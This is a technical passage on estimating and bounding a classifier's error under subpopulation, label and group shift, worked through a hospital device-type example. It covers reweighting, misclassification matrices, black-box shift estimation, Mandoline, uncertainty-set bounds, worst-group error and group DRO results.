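### Time windows and unrepresentative samples

A longer window contains more cases, but the older ones may not reflect the current mix. Suppose the 2,000 cases arrived over ten weeks, 200 a week, while type C's share rose steadily from 26% to 44% and type A's fell by the same amount. The ten-week average still gives 10.6%, but the mix in the last week gives 12.0%.

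Counting only the last week removes this lag and gives a standard error of 0.51 points. Counting the last two weeks is the best compromise here, with a standard error of 0.36 points and a lag of 0.16 points. The best window is shorter when the mix changes quickly and longer when few cases arrive. When the mix varies by season, a window that ends in August gives little information about the mix in January, however many cases it contains.

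A larger sample doesn't help if some kinds of case are more likely to enter it than others. Suppose the 2,000 cases come from an archive that stores every image from types A and B but only half of those from type C, because portable machines often lose their connection. There would then be 1,400 type C cases for every 800 from type A and 500 from type B, so type C's true share would be 52%, and the target error would be 13.0% instead of 10.6%. The shares can be corrected by dividing each device type's count by the fraction of its images that the archive stores. That fraction has to come from another source, such as billing records or the machines' counters.

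Selection can distort the labelled cases too. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) evaluates a classifier on audio clips picked for labelling by their diversity instead of at random. These clips made the classifier look less accurate than it was on the full evaluation set. With up to 300 labelled clips, weights from a logistic regression brought the estimate close to the full-set accuracy. This correction needs a representative unlabelled set.

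### Misrecorded groups

Suppose staff log 20% of type C cases as type B, in both the source and the deployment data, and that the classifier does equally well on the misrecorded type C cases and the others. The logged data then look like this:

| Logged device | Source cases | Errors | Error rate | Deployment cases | Share | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 96 | 4% | 800 | 40% | 1.6% |
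| B | 1,280 | 112 | 8.75% | 640 | 32% | 2.8% |
| C | 320 | 64 | 20% | 560 | 28% | 5.6% |
| All | 4,000 | 272 | 6.8% | 2,000 | 100% | 10.0% |

Reweighting by logged device gives an error rate of 10.0%, while the true figure is still 10.6%. The gap comes from logged group B, where type C devices account for 80 of 1,280 cases (6%) in the source but 140 of 640 (22%) in deployment. At the group's source error rate of 8.75%, the classifier would make 56 mistakes on the 640 deployment cases, but it makes 68. The 12 extra mistakes are 0.6% of the deployment caseload. The logged groups therefore don't satisfy the assumption of subpopulation shift, even though nothing has changed within any real device type and devices are misrecorded in the same way in both datasets.

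The correction uses a *misclassification matrix*, which lists, for each true device type, the probability of each possible log entry. The logged share of device l is

logged share of l = Σ P(logged as l | true device g) × q_g

with the sum running over the true devices g. There is one equation for each device, and solving them recovers the true shares. Staff log 80% of type C cases correctly, so its true share is 28%/0.8 = 35%. A fifth of that, or 7%, sits in logged group B, which leaves 32% − 7% = 25% for the real type B.

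The group error rates need the same correction. The 64 mistakes in logged group C imply 64/0.8 = 80 for the real type C. The other 16 were logged in group B, and subtracting them from that group's mistakes leaves 96 for the real type B. Dividing by the corrected numbers of cases gives error rates of 20% for type C and 8% for type B, and the reweighted error is again 10.6%. Correcting only the shares and keeping the logged error rates would give 10.8%, which is too high.

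For this correction to work, the matrix must be invertible, meaning that different devices produce different patterns of log entries. If staff logged half of type B as C and half of type C as B, the analyst could not use the log to divide cases between the two. The matrix must also apply to both datasets, unless there is a separate one for each. If staff misrecord 30% of type C cases in deployment but the analyst uses the source figure of 20%, the correction gives an inaccurate estimate of 10.1%.

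The method also assumes that, within a device type, logging errors are independent of classifier errors. This could easily fail, since a damaged image might confuse both the staff and the classifier. If the classifier's error rate were 40% on misrecorded type C cases and 15% on the others, the rate for the type as a whole would still be 20%, but the correction would give a target error of 9.3%.

The matrix usually comes from an audit that checks the true device for a sample of cases. An audit of 100 type C cases measures a misrecording rate of 20% with a standard error of 4 points. Using 16% or 24% instead of 20% changes the final estimate by less than 0.2 points, so even a small audit is worthwhile here.

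### Groups inferred from proxies

Sometimes group membership is not recorded. American health data, for example, often lack reliable information on race and ethnicity, so analysts use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates the probability that a person identifies with each of six groups from their surname and neighbourhood. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) examines how using such probabilities in place of the true groups affects measures of classifier performance.

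Their weighted estimate counts each case in proportion to its probability of belonging to the group. For an error rate, it divides the sum of the probabilities over the misclassified cases by their sum over all cases. The bias of this estimate in a large sample is

bias = [(1 − W) R_S ε − W (1 − R_S) ε′]/p_g

where W is the weighted estimate, R_S is the overall source error and p_g is the group's true share. The two unknowns are ε, the average amount by which the probabilities overstate membership among misclassified cases, and ε′, the same quantity among correctly classified cases.

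In the running example, suppose a program predicts the device from features of the image file. Type C makes up 29.4% of the misclassified source cases, but the program's average probability of type C over those cases is 24.4%. Its average is correct for the correctly classified cases. The estimated error rate for type C is then 17.2% instead of 20%. If the probabilities had been too low by the same proportion in both sets of cases, the estimate would have been correct, because the numerator and denominator would have shrunk by the same factor.

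Since no one can measure ε and ε′ without the true groups, Wastvedt and colleagues offer two ways to proceed. One is a sensitivity analysis, in which the user chooses plausible ranges for both quantities and calculates the resulting range of error rates. The other is a bound on the bias:

|bias| ≤ (1 + W) × |1 − p̂_g/p_g|

p̂_g is the average membership probability over all cases. The true share p_g must come from an outside source, such as a census or purchase records for the devices. In the example, p̂_C is 9.66% and p_C is 10%, so the bound is 4.0 points. The actual bias is 2.8 points.

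The bound requires the net membership error among misclassified cases to be no larger than the net error over all cases, with both measured as a share of the whole dataset. This condition holds if the probabilities err in the same direction for misclassified and correctly classified cases. When they err in opposite directions, the bound can fail. If the program in the example also overstated type C among the correctly classified cases by just enough to bring the average back to 10%, the bound would be zero, even though the estimated error rate would be 16.6%, which is 3.4 points too low.

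How much this matters depends on the proxy and the group. Wastvedt and colleagues cite the *AUC* of the surname method, which is the probability that a random member of a group gets a higher membership probability than a random non-member; 0.5 is chance. The AUC is between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. In most of the paper's simulations, sampling error was larger than the bias from the proxy, except where group and outcome were strongly related in ways the proxy did not capture.

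They also applied the sensitivity analysis to an osteoporosis algorithm, using 100,000 records of women on Medicare. Some differences in false-positive rates between groups remained even when they assumed large errors in the probabilities, provided those errors were unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes. In a scenario they consider extreme, with perfectly correlated errors and estimated group shares off by a fifth, the ranges for all four groups overlapped.

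Membership probabilities that are accurate in the source data depend on the source mix, so averaging them over the deployment data biases the estimated shares towards that mix. This problem does not arise in a study of one dataset. If the file features carried no information, the program would give every case a 10% probability of being type C, its share in the source, and the average in deployment would still be 10% when the true share is 35%. Better features reduce this bias but do not eliminate it. It is safer to assign each case to one group, measure the misclassification matrix on source cases whose device is known, and solve for the shares as before.

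### Groups that depend on the true label

The same algebra works when the groups include the true label, with the classifier's own predictions replacing the log entries. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed this method, *black-box shift estimation*, for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). They later learned that epidemiologists had used a forerunner in 1966. Their motivating example is a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. These percentages may differ from the true pneumonia rates because the classifier makes mistakes.

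Suppose that 80 of the 400 type C source cases have the disease. The classifier misses 32 of them and wrongly flags 48 of the 320 healthy cases, which adds up to the 80 mistakes in the original table. Its detection rate t is 60% and its false-alarm rate a is 15%. If a share d of the type C patients in deployment has the disease, the classifier will flag a share

f = d × t + (1 − d) × a

Solving for d gives d = (f − a)/(t − a). If the classifier flags 231 of the 700 deployment cases, or 33%, the estimated disease rate is (0.33 − 0.15)/0.45 = 40%, up from 20% in the source. The error rate on type C therefore rises from 20% to 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% = 25%.

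With more than two labels, there is one such equation for each label. The coefficients form a *confusion matrix*, which records how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true label, and inverting this matrix gives the new label proportions. The method assumes that the change is a label shift, that every target label appears in the source, and that the matrix is invertible. The classifier only has to respond differently to different labels, so it doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated.

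If the classifier barely distinguishes the labels, small errors in the counts become large errors in the proportions. With two labels, the formula divides by the gap t − a. When the gap is 45 points, random variation in the 700 deployment cases gives the estimated disease rate a standard error of 3.9 points. If the detection rate were only 25%, the gap would be 10 points and the standard error nearly 15. The estimate is negative when the share of cases flagged is below the false-alarm rate. For any number of labels, Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error in the estimated label weights is inversely proportional to the square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is zero when the classifier cannot tell some of the labels apart.

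Errors in the matrix also make the estimated proportions less certain. In the example, the detection rate comes from only 80 diseased source cases. When this and the other sampling errors are included, the estimate of 25% for type C has a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 2 points for the original 20%.

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, make the inversion more stable by penalising large estimated shifts. They then multiply the estimated shift by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller when there is less data. On two standard image datasets, their estimated weights had about a tenth of the error of earlier methods when the shift and the target sample were both large. They designed the method to train a better classifier, and it needs care when used to set an upper limit on error because it moves the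 estimate towards "no shift". In the example, it would understate the rise from 20% to 25%.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two other options. A "soft" confusion matrix uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its final decisions. Maximum likelihood finds the label proportions that best explain the predictions without inverting the matrix, but it treats the classifier's probabilities as the true ones. For data that arrive continuously, *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) repeats the matrix calculation in each period and notes that the inversion can amplify small errors in the matrix.

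None of these methods can distinguish a rise in the disease rate from a change in the images. The classifier would also flag 33% of type C cases if the disease rate had stayed at 20% and the false-alarm rate had risen from 15% to 26%. The calculation would still give an error rate of 25%, but the true rate would be 29%.

A single confusion matrix for the whole caseload has a further weakness. If the classifier detects disease better on type A than on type C, its overall detection rate falls as type C becomes more common, even though nothing has changed on either device. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, avoid this by estimating the disease rate separately within each recorded group. They assume label shift within each group, and the group proportions may change too. The target error is then

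R_T = Σ q_g [d_g (1 − t_g) + (1 − d_g) a_g]

The rates t_g and a_g come from the labelled source data, and q_g and d_g from the unlabelled target data. This is the reweighted error for groups defined by both device and label. If the disease rate rose only on type C, the target error in the example would be 12.35% instead of 10.6%. The estimate is less precise, however, with the standard error rising from 0.74 to about 1.3 points.

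In Asiaee and Aryan's experiments, inverting the confusion matrix and a maximum-likelihood method gave nearly identical results. Once each group had at least 500 unlabelled cases, estimating the disease rates was not the limiting factor. Their synthetic data and resampled census data satisfied the assumption by construction, so the results show how much data the method needs but not how often the assumption holds in a hospital. The method also requires knowing which group each deployment case belongs to.

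Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, start from the same assumption but let the group variable be a number such as age. For each label, they assume that the logarithm of the ratio between target and source frequencies changes linearly with that number. They can recover the shift under two fairly mild conditions: the other features must help to predict the label at enough different values of the group variable, and no combination of features may make the label certain. The method avoids dividing age into bands, but its estimate depends on the linear form being roughly right.

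### Mandoline and overlapping slices

Many properties that affect a classifier's error rate can overlap, unlike device types. An image can be blurry, come from an elderly patient and show a chest drain. Eight yes-or-no properties give 256 combinations, usually too many for the labelled data. Mandoline, a 2021 method by Chen and colleagues, estimates weights for such properties without treating each combination as a separate group.

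The rules that users write for it, called *slicing functions*, return yes or no for each case, or abstain. A rule might check whether a comment contains the word "not". Mandoline applies the rules to the labelled source cases and the unlabelled target cases, and then models the weight of a case as

w = constant × exp(Σ δ_i g_i + Σ δ_ij g_i g_j)

Here g_i is +1 if the case belongs to slice i and −1 if it doesn't. The second sum covers only pairs of slices the user has marked as related, and each slice can have at most one partner. Mandoline chooses the coefficients δ that bring the weighted source distribution as close as possible to the target distribution. If the slices contain no mistakes, each slice and each marked pair then has the same share of the weighted source cases as of the target cases. With the three device types as slices, the weights would equal q_g/p_g and the estimate would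 be 10.6%.

For noisy slices, the user supplies two small correction matrices per slice, one for the source and one for the target. They give the probability that a case truly has the property, given what the rule returned. The misclassification matrix instead gives the probability of a log entry given the true device. Unlike those probabilities, the ones in the correction matrices depend on the mix of cases. In the misrecording example, staff log 20% of type C cases as B in both datasets, but the probability that a case logged as B is really type C rises from 6% in the source to 22% in the target. Mandoline's user would have to know the 22% figure, which requires either an audit of deployment cases or a prior estimate of the shares.

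Chen and colleagues prove a bound that divides the error of the estimate into three parts. The first is bias from relevant properties that shift but that no slice captures. The second is bias from inaccurate correction matrices, which grows with the largest weight. The third is random error, which is proportional to the largest estimated weight divided by the square root of the number of source cases. Coarse slices reduce random error by keeping the weights small, but they capture less of the shift. The bound accounts for this trade-off, but users can't certify a particular estimate with it, because calculating the first part requires knowing the properties they left out.

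The experiments compare Mandoline with the unweighted source accuracy and with three methods that calculate weights from all the features. The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, except for one row that shows the largest difference.

| Test | Unweighted | Best other weighting method | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photos, more blurry images | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
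| Online comments, different identity groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs, new genres, three labels | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, largest difference for any model | 15.6 | 14.6 | 5.9 |
| Sentence pairs, new genres, two labels | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

In the test with face photos, Chen and colleagues raised the share of blurry images from 1% to 30%. The classifier was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones. The average of these accuracies, weighted by the new proportions, is 95.6%, which was the true target accuracy. With "blurry" as its only slice, Mandoline amounted to the same calculation. The other methods had to find the relevant change among all the image features.

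In the test with comments, Chen and colleagues changed how often the text mentioned eight identities, such as "male" or "female". One of the other methods did better than Mandoline. The researchers then replaced the dataset's annotations with keyword rules, such as marking a comment "male" if it contained "male", "man" or "men". The estimate remained within 0.10 points of the truth, so moderately noisy rules did not harm its accuracy.

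In both tests, the researchers created the shift by changing the mix along the slices they later used. In the harder sentence-pair test, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the target data come from a wider range of genres. The slices recorded only the model's predicted class and its uncertainty. Mandoline clearly beat the alternatives across eight models, but an average difference of 3.6 points is almost as large as the whole composition effect in the running example.

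In another test, the accuracy of Mandoline's estimate depended heavily on the choice of slices. The target data were sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence does not follow from the first in half of these pairs, compared with 1.7% of such pairs in the original source data. The researchers added 1% of the new pairs to the source. With one slice for shared words, Mandoline's estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. Adding the output of a classifier trained to tell source from target cases reduced it to 0.6, and that classifier alone would have given an error of 1.2. A user who had no target labels and stopped at the first slice could not have measured the 16.9-point error directly.

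In the film review experiment, Chen and colleagues used only the uncertainty slices to estimate accuracy on four other sentiment datasets. The average difference between estimated and actual accuracy ranged from 0.2 points for Amazon reviews to 4.7 for Twitter posts, the dataset with the 23-point drop. Such estimates can be used to detect a serious decline, but not to guarantee an error limit of a few per cent.

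A later comparison of methods, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), describes Mandoline alongside methods that need no groups. One estimates accuracy as the classifier's average confidence, which is correct if the classifier is well calibrated on the target data. Another trains the same model twice, with different random starting points or data order, and estimates the error as the rate at which the two versions disagree. These methods replace the assumption of stable groups with assumptions about the classifier's behaviour on the new data, which are just as hard to check without labels.

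## Upper bounds when proportions are uncertain, and the role of worst-group error

The reweighted error of 10.6% applies to one mix of devices. A hospital planning for next year does not know its future mix, and neither does a manufacturer selling to new hospitals. They may still be able to say which mixes are plausible. An upper bound on the target error is then the highest value the weighted average can reach over all those mixes:

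bound = max Σ q_g U_g, over all proportions q in Q

Q is the set of allowed proportions, and U_g is an upper limit on the error rate in group g.

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* calls Q an "uncertainty set" and notes that it often contains every distribution within some distance of the source. If that distance is defined over individual cases, Q can include implausible caseloads, such as one made up mostly of cases the classifier gets wrong. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by allowing only mixtures of known groups. All the sets below also contain only such mixtures, and all the bounds assume that each group's error rate stays the same.

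### Splitting the failure probability

The bound can fail if a group's true error rate exceeds its limit or if the true proportions lie outside Q. If these events have probabilities of at most δ₁ and δ₂, then the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, by the union bound.

Suppose we allow a total failure probability of 5% and give 4% to the error rates and 1% to the proportions. Each of the three exact binomial limits then gets 1.33%, and the limits are 4.98% for type A, 9.91% for type B and 24.82% for type C. To see which proportions matter, we can rewrite the weighted average as

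Σ q_g U_g = U_A + (U_B − U_A)(q_B + q_C) + (U_C − U_B) q_C

The sum rises with type C's share and with the combined share of B and C, so we only need upper limits on these two shares. The 2,000 deployment cases give exact limits of 37.8% and 62.8%, each with a failure probability of 0.5%. The resulting bound on the target error is 13.7%.

Splitting the 5% equally would give a bound of 13.9%. Giving more of it to the error rates is better because they are the larger source of uncertainty, but the choice makes little difference. One should fix the split, like the choice of groups, before seeing the data. With known proportions, the same group limits gave 13.05%.

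The direct normal limit in the previous section was only 11.85%, but its coverage is approximate and it applies to a single mix.

Sometimes Q comes from a judgement, such as "type C will never exceed 40% of cases", and has no known failure probability. The full 5% allowance for failure can then go to the error rates, but the bound depends on the judgement being right.

Unless limits are mentioned, the remaining calculations use the observed error rates of 4%, 8% and 20%. This separates the effect of uncertain proportions from that of sampling error in the error rates.

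### An interval for each share

Suppose a hospital expects from its purchasing plans that type A will supply 30–60% of next year's cases, type B 20–35% and type C 10–40%. The highest possible error is found by starting each group at its lowest share, which accounts for 60% of the cases, and then assigning the remaining 40% to the groups in descending order of error rate, filling each to its maximum before moving to the next. Type C has the highest error rate (20%), so its share rises by 30 points to its maximum of 40%. The last 10 points go to type B, which has the next highest rate (8%), and bring its share to 30%. The error for this mix is 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.4 × 20% = 11.6%.

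No other allowed mix has a higher error. If a mix leaves one group below its maximum share while a group with a lower error rate is above its minimum, moving some share from the second group to the first raises the overall error. Only the mix from this procedure leaves no such move. For a valid mix to exist, the minimum shares must add up to at most 100% and the maximum shares to at least 100%.

### Total variation distance

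Purchasing plans are not always available, but a hospital may know roughly how much its mix tends to move. If it knows the total variation distance ρ (the share of the caseload that has to change groups) but not the direction of the shift, the bound from the first section applies:

R_T ≤ R_S + ρ (R_max − R_min)

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest group error rates.

The proof starts from the change in error, Σ (q_g − p_g) R_g. Because both sets of proportions sum to 1, some groups gain a total share of ρ and the others lose the same amount. The gains add at most ρ × R_max to the error and the losses subtract at least ρ × R_min, so the error rises by at most ρ(R_max − R_min), which is the second term of the bound.

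In the example, where ρ is 0.25, the formula gives 10.8%. For larger distances, it can overstate the highest possible error, because it takes all the lost share from type A, even when A's share is too small. At a distance of 0.7, it gives 18.0%, but the worst possible mix takes 60 percentage points from A and 10 from B and has an error of 17.6%.

The set can be centred on a mix other than the source mix. If the hospital's device mix has never moved by more than 0.1 in a year, a forecast for next year can start from the current deployment mix and allow a further shift of 0.1. The upper bound on error is then 10.6% + 0.1 × 16 points = 12.2%.

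### Chi-square distance

Total variation treats a shift of five percentage points in the same way whether the group starts at 60% or at 1%. The *chi-square distance* divides each squared change by the group's source share, so rapid growth in a rare group counts for more:

χ² = Σ (q_g − p_g)²/p_g

In the example, type A contributes 0.067, type B 0.008 and type C 0.625, for a total of 0.70. The corresponding bound is

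R_T ≤ R_S + √(χ² × Var_p(R_g))

Here Var_p(R_g) is the variance of the group error rates, weighted by their source shares.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since the changes in share add up to zero, subtracting the constant R_S from every error rate leaves the change in error the same:

R_T − R_S = Σ (q_g − p_g)(R_g − R_S)

Each term is the product of (q_g − p_g)/√p_g and √p_g (R_g − R_S). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of these products is at most √(χ² · Var_p(R_g)), where χ² is the sum of the first factor's squares and Var_p(R_g) is the sum of the second factor's squares.

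With the example's numbers, the variance is 0.002256 and √(0.70 × 0.002256) is 4.0 percentage points, so the bound is again 10.8%. The mix that reaches it has 30% type A, 36% type B and 33% type C, and its weights q_g/p_g rise linearly with the group error rate. When χ² exceeds about 2.9, this linear rule would give type A a negative share, so the formula overstates the highest possible error.

The bounds from the two distances agree here but can differ greatly when a rare group has a high error rate. Suppose one source case in a thousand came from a device type D with an error rate of 60%, while the other devices kept their relative shares. The total variation bound for a distance of 0.25 would be 20.9%, because it allows D to grow from 0.1% to 25.1% of cases. The chi-square bound for a distance of 0.70 would be 11.1%, because it limits D to 2.7%. Whether that limit is sensible depends on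 the reason for the shift, and it is too low if a hospital might buy a whole fleet of a new device.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the mean and variance of group losses to bound the largest one. It applies the bound to groups inferred by a program, and the bound carries over to the true groups if each true group is close in total variation distance to an inferred one.

### A cap on growth

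Another option is to cap the ratio q_g/p_g at c for every group. The error is then highest when each group gets c times its source share, starting with the group that has the highest error rate, until the shares add up to 100%. With a cap of 2, type C gets 20%, type B gets 60% and type A gets the remaining 20%, for an error of 9.6%.

This bound is lower than the reweighted error of 10.6%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that no type's share grows by more than the cap, and type C's share has grown 3.5-fold. Counting the deployed devices of each type would reveal this growth without any labels. With a cap of 3.5, type C gets 35% of the weight and type B the other 65%, and the bound is 12.2%.

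The bound for a cap of c equals the average error over the worst 1/c of the source cases, with cases ordered by their group's error rate. For a cap of 2, the worst half is all the cases from types C and B, plus a sixth of those from type A. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses a related idea in training, where the goal is low average error in every "large enough" subpopulation.

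The table compares the sets. The last column replaces the observed error rates with the earlier union of exact binomial limits, which gives the full 5% to the error rates.

| Allowed proportions | Worst mix (A / B / C) | Bound from observed rates | Bound from 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mix only | 40 / 25 / 35 | 10.6% | 13.1% |
| Cap of 2 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Total variation up to 0.25 | 35 / 30 / 35 | 10.8% | 13.3% |
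| Chi-square up to 0.70 | 30 / 36 / 33 | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Intervals from purchasing plans | 30 / 30 / 40 | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| Cap of 3.5 | 0 / 65 / 35 | 12.2% | 15.0% |
| Any mix | 0 / 0 / 100 | 20.0% | 24.6% |

The chi-square row shows the worst mix for the observed rates. With the limits, the worst mix is slightly different.

### How far type C can grow

A hospital with a fixed tolerance can turn the calculation around and ask which mixes are acceptable. Suppose it tolerates an error of 12% and expects types A and B to keep their deployment ratio of 40 to 25. Their average error rate is then 5.54%. If type C supplies a share s of the cases, the target error is

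5.54% + s × 14.46 points

This reaches 12% when s is 44.7%, so type C could grow from 35% to about 45% of cases before the error passed the tolerance. If we use the 95% limits instead of the observed rates, type C could make up only 29% of cases. Its current share of 35% is already above that, so the hospital can't yet rule out an error above 12%.

### Worst-group error as the limit for every mix

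When nothing is known about the future mix, Q contains every possible set of proportions. The highest target error is then the worst-group error, R_max. Since every group error rate is at most R_max and the proportions add up to 1,

Σ q_g R_g ≤ Σ q_g R_max = R_max

A caseload drawn entirely from the worst group has an error of R_max. Any smaller upper bound would fail for that caseload, so R_max is the tightest upper bound that holds for every mix of groups. Sagawa and colleagues derive the same result from linear programming, because a linear function over all possible proportions reaches its maximum at a corner, where one group supplies all the cases.

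"Every mix" means every mix of these groups at their present error rates. Some type C images are harder than others, so a caseload of only the hardest ones could have an error rate above 20%. That would be a within-group shift, which changing the proportions of the three device types cannot reproduce.

### Why the largest estimated rate is too high on average

The obvious estimate of the worst-group error is the largest observed group error rate. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (Rajkumar, 2022) studies the same problem with the success rates of groups of job applicants. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the largest observed rate is on average at least as high as the largest true rate. Picking the largest observed rate tends to select groups whose observed error exceeds their true error by chance.

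If ten groups each have 50 labelled cases and a true error rate of 10%, the largest observed rate will average about 17%. With 500 cases per group, it will still average about 12%. In the running example, the bias is negligible because type C's observed rate is 12 points above type B's, and sampling error is very unlikely to reverse their order.

Rajkumar suggests cross-fitting as a remedy. Cross-fitting divides the labelled cases into several parts, uses all but one part to find the group with the highest error rate, and measures that group's error rate on the part left out. It repeats this for every part and averages the results. In the ten-group example, the resulting estimate is 10% on average. But if the true rates differ and the data are scarce, the method will sometimes pick a group that is not the worst. The estimate is then too low on average, so it cannot serve as an upper bound.

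The uncorrected estimate isn't an upper bound either. When one group is clearly the worst, the largest observed rate is that group's observed rate, which is below its true rate in about half of all samples.

The largest of the groups' separate 95% upper limits is a 95% upper limit on worst-group error, with no correction needed for the number of groups. It is at least as high as the limit for the group that is truly worst, so it can be too low only if that group's limit is too low, which happens in at most 5% of samples. This holds even if nobody knows which group is worst. In the example, this method gives 23.6%, compared with 24.6% from the union of limits.

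### Small groups and loose limits

Small groups tend to determine this limit because their own limits are high. Suppose the source data also contained ten cases of type D, with one mistake. Type D's exact 95% limit would be 39.4%, so the limit on worst-group error would rise from 23.6% to 39.4%. With four mistakes in 40 cases, type D's limit would be 21.4%, and type C would again determine the limit on worst-group error.

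If type D supplies only 1% of deployment cases, an error rate of 39.4% would add 0.4 points to the target error. An upper bound that allows D to supply every case is then a poor guide to the hospital's actual risk. Merging D with another group would lower the bound but could hide a real difference in error rates. Collecting more labels from D or limiting its share in Q would be better.

Even the 20% error rate of type C, which has plenty of cases, can be too pessimistic as an upper bound. If type C supplies at most 40% of cases and the other two types keep their ratio, the error is at most 11.3%, which meets the hospital's 12% tolerance. A decision based on worst-group error would still reject the classifier. Worst-group error makes more sense for a manufacturer whose next customer may own only type C devices. It also matters when each group's patients need protection in their own right,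 because a low average error does not help a patient scanned on type C.

### Training to lower worst-group error

If the limit is too high, one can train a different classifier. Standard training minimises the average loss over all training cases, where the loss measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. A group with 1% of the cases has little effect on this average. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) instead minimises the largest group loss. It gives each group a weight and, at every step, multiplies that weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small constant. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so that groups with high losses count for more until their losses fall, and updates the classifier to reduce the weighted loss.

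Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs (Waterbirds), celebrity portraits (CelebA) and pairs of sentences (MultiNLI). They defined groups by the label and a misleading attribute. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

Their large neural networks could fit the training cases almost perfectly, which left the losses close to zero in every group. Reweighting then had almost no effect on worst-group accuracy in CelebA and MultiNLI. The failures appeared only on new cases. Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped training early, before the networks could memorise the training data:

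| Dataset | Standard training, average accuracy | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO with early stopping, average accuracy | Group DRO with early stopping, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

In CelebA, worst-group error fell from 58.9% to 11.7%, while average error rose from 5.2% to 8.2%.

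Sagawa and colleagues also proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of training cases in the group and C is a constant set by the user. This is similar to replacing observed error rates with upper limits, since smaller groups get larger margins. The gap between training and test accuracy motivated the idea. In one of their models, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point for the largest.

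Lowering the worst-group error can raise or lower the target error, depending on the group proportions. Suppose retraining lowered type C's error rate from 20% to 14% but raised type A's from 4% to 6% and type B's from 8% to 9%. The source error would rise from 6.8% to 7.7%, but the reweighted error would fall from 10.6% to 9.6%. Retraining produces a different classifier, so the error rate in each group has to be measured again.

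### Recent results on tabular data

Kim, Jo and Chae's 2026 paper applies group DRO to TabPFN, a pretrained model for data in tables. TabPFN predicts the label of a new case by a weighted vote among labelled examples. The paper's adaptation changes the weights by training a network that contains 0.016% of the model's parameters. The adaptation does not need group labels because it forms groups by clustering similar cases within each label.

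On five standard datasets, TabPFN's accuracy was 73.8% averaged over the groups and 47.9% on the worst group. Robust adaptation raised these to 79.3% and 72.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning left worst-group accuracy at 48.0%, so further training alone does not explain the improvement. Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation with two common and two rare groups. For a typical case from a rare group, examples from the same group carried 23% of the weight in the vote before adaptation and 56% afterwards.

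The gains were much smaller on American census data, where the task was to predict income. In three tests within single states, average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, however, it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

These groups pair an attribute with the true label, so their error rates are not comparable with those of the device types. On type C, as in the previous section, the classifier misses 40% of diseased cases and wrongly flags 15% of healthy ones. Type C's error rate is 20% as a device group, but the worst-group error is at least 40% if the groups also include the label. If a different decision threshold made both rates 25%, the worst-group error among these two groups would fall from 40% to 25%, but type C's overall error rate would rise from 20% to 25%. Large improvements on benchmarks with label-based groups may therefore come partly from trading one type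 of mistake for another, and they need not reduce the error rate on any device type.

The mean accuracy that Kim and colleagues report gives every group the same weight, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes on the original mix of cases. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, four of them medical, training more than 10,000 models. They found that current methods improve worst-group accuracy under some types of subpopulation shift but not others, and that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures.

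On the older benchmarks, Wang and colleagues raised average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0% compared with methods that had the same access to group labels. Most of the figures for those methods came from earlier publications with their own protocols, so a small part of the gain may come from differences in protocol.

### Tests on clinical data

Results on clinical data have been less encouraging. In the 2021 comparison of hospital models, Pfohl and colleagues compared standard training on all patients with five versions of DRO, separate models for each group, balanced sampling, and choosing models by their worst-group performance. They used five prediction tasks and three databases of patient records, with groups defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. None of the alternatives consistently improved on standard training. When patients were grouped by age, DRO worsened predictions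 of death in hospital, particularly for younger patients. The peer-reviewed version from 2022 reports the same overall finding.

One reason may be that some outcomes are harder to predict, whatever weight a group receives. In the largest dataset, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. Pfohl and colleagues found that losses were generally higher in groups with more deaths, but a group's loss was only weakly related to how well the model ranked its patients by risk. Group DRO based on loss may therefore focus on a group whose loss cannot fall much further. The study used large datasets and defined groups by single attributes, so it may have missed benefits for small datasets or combinations of attributes.

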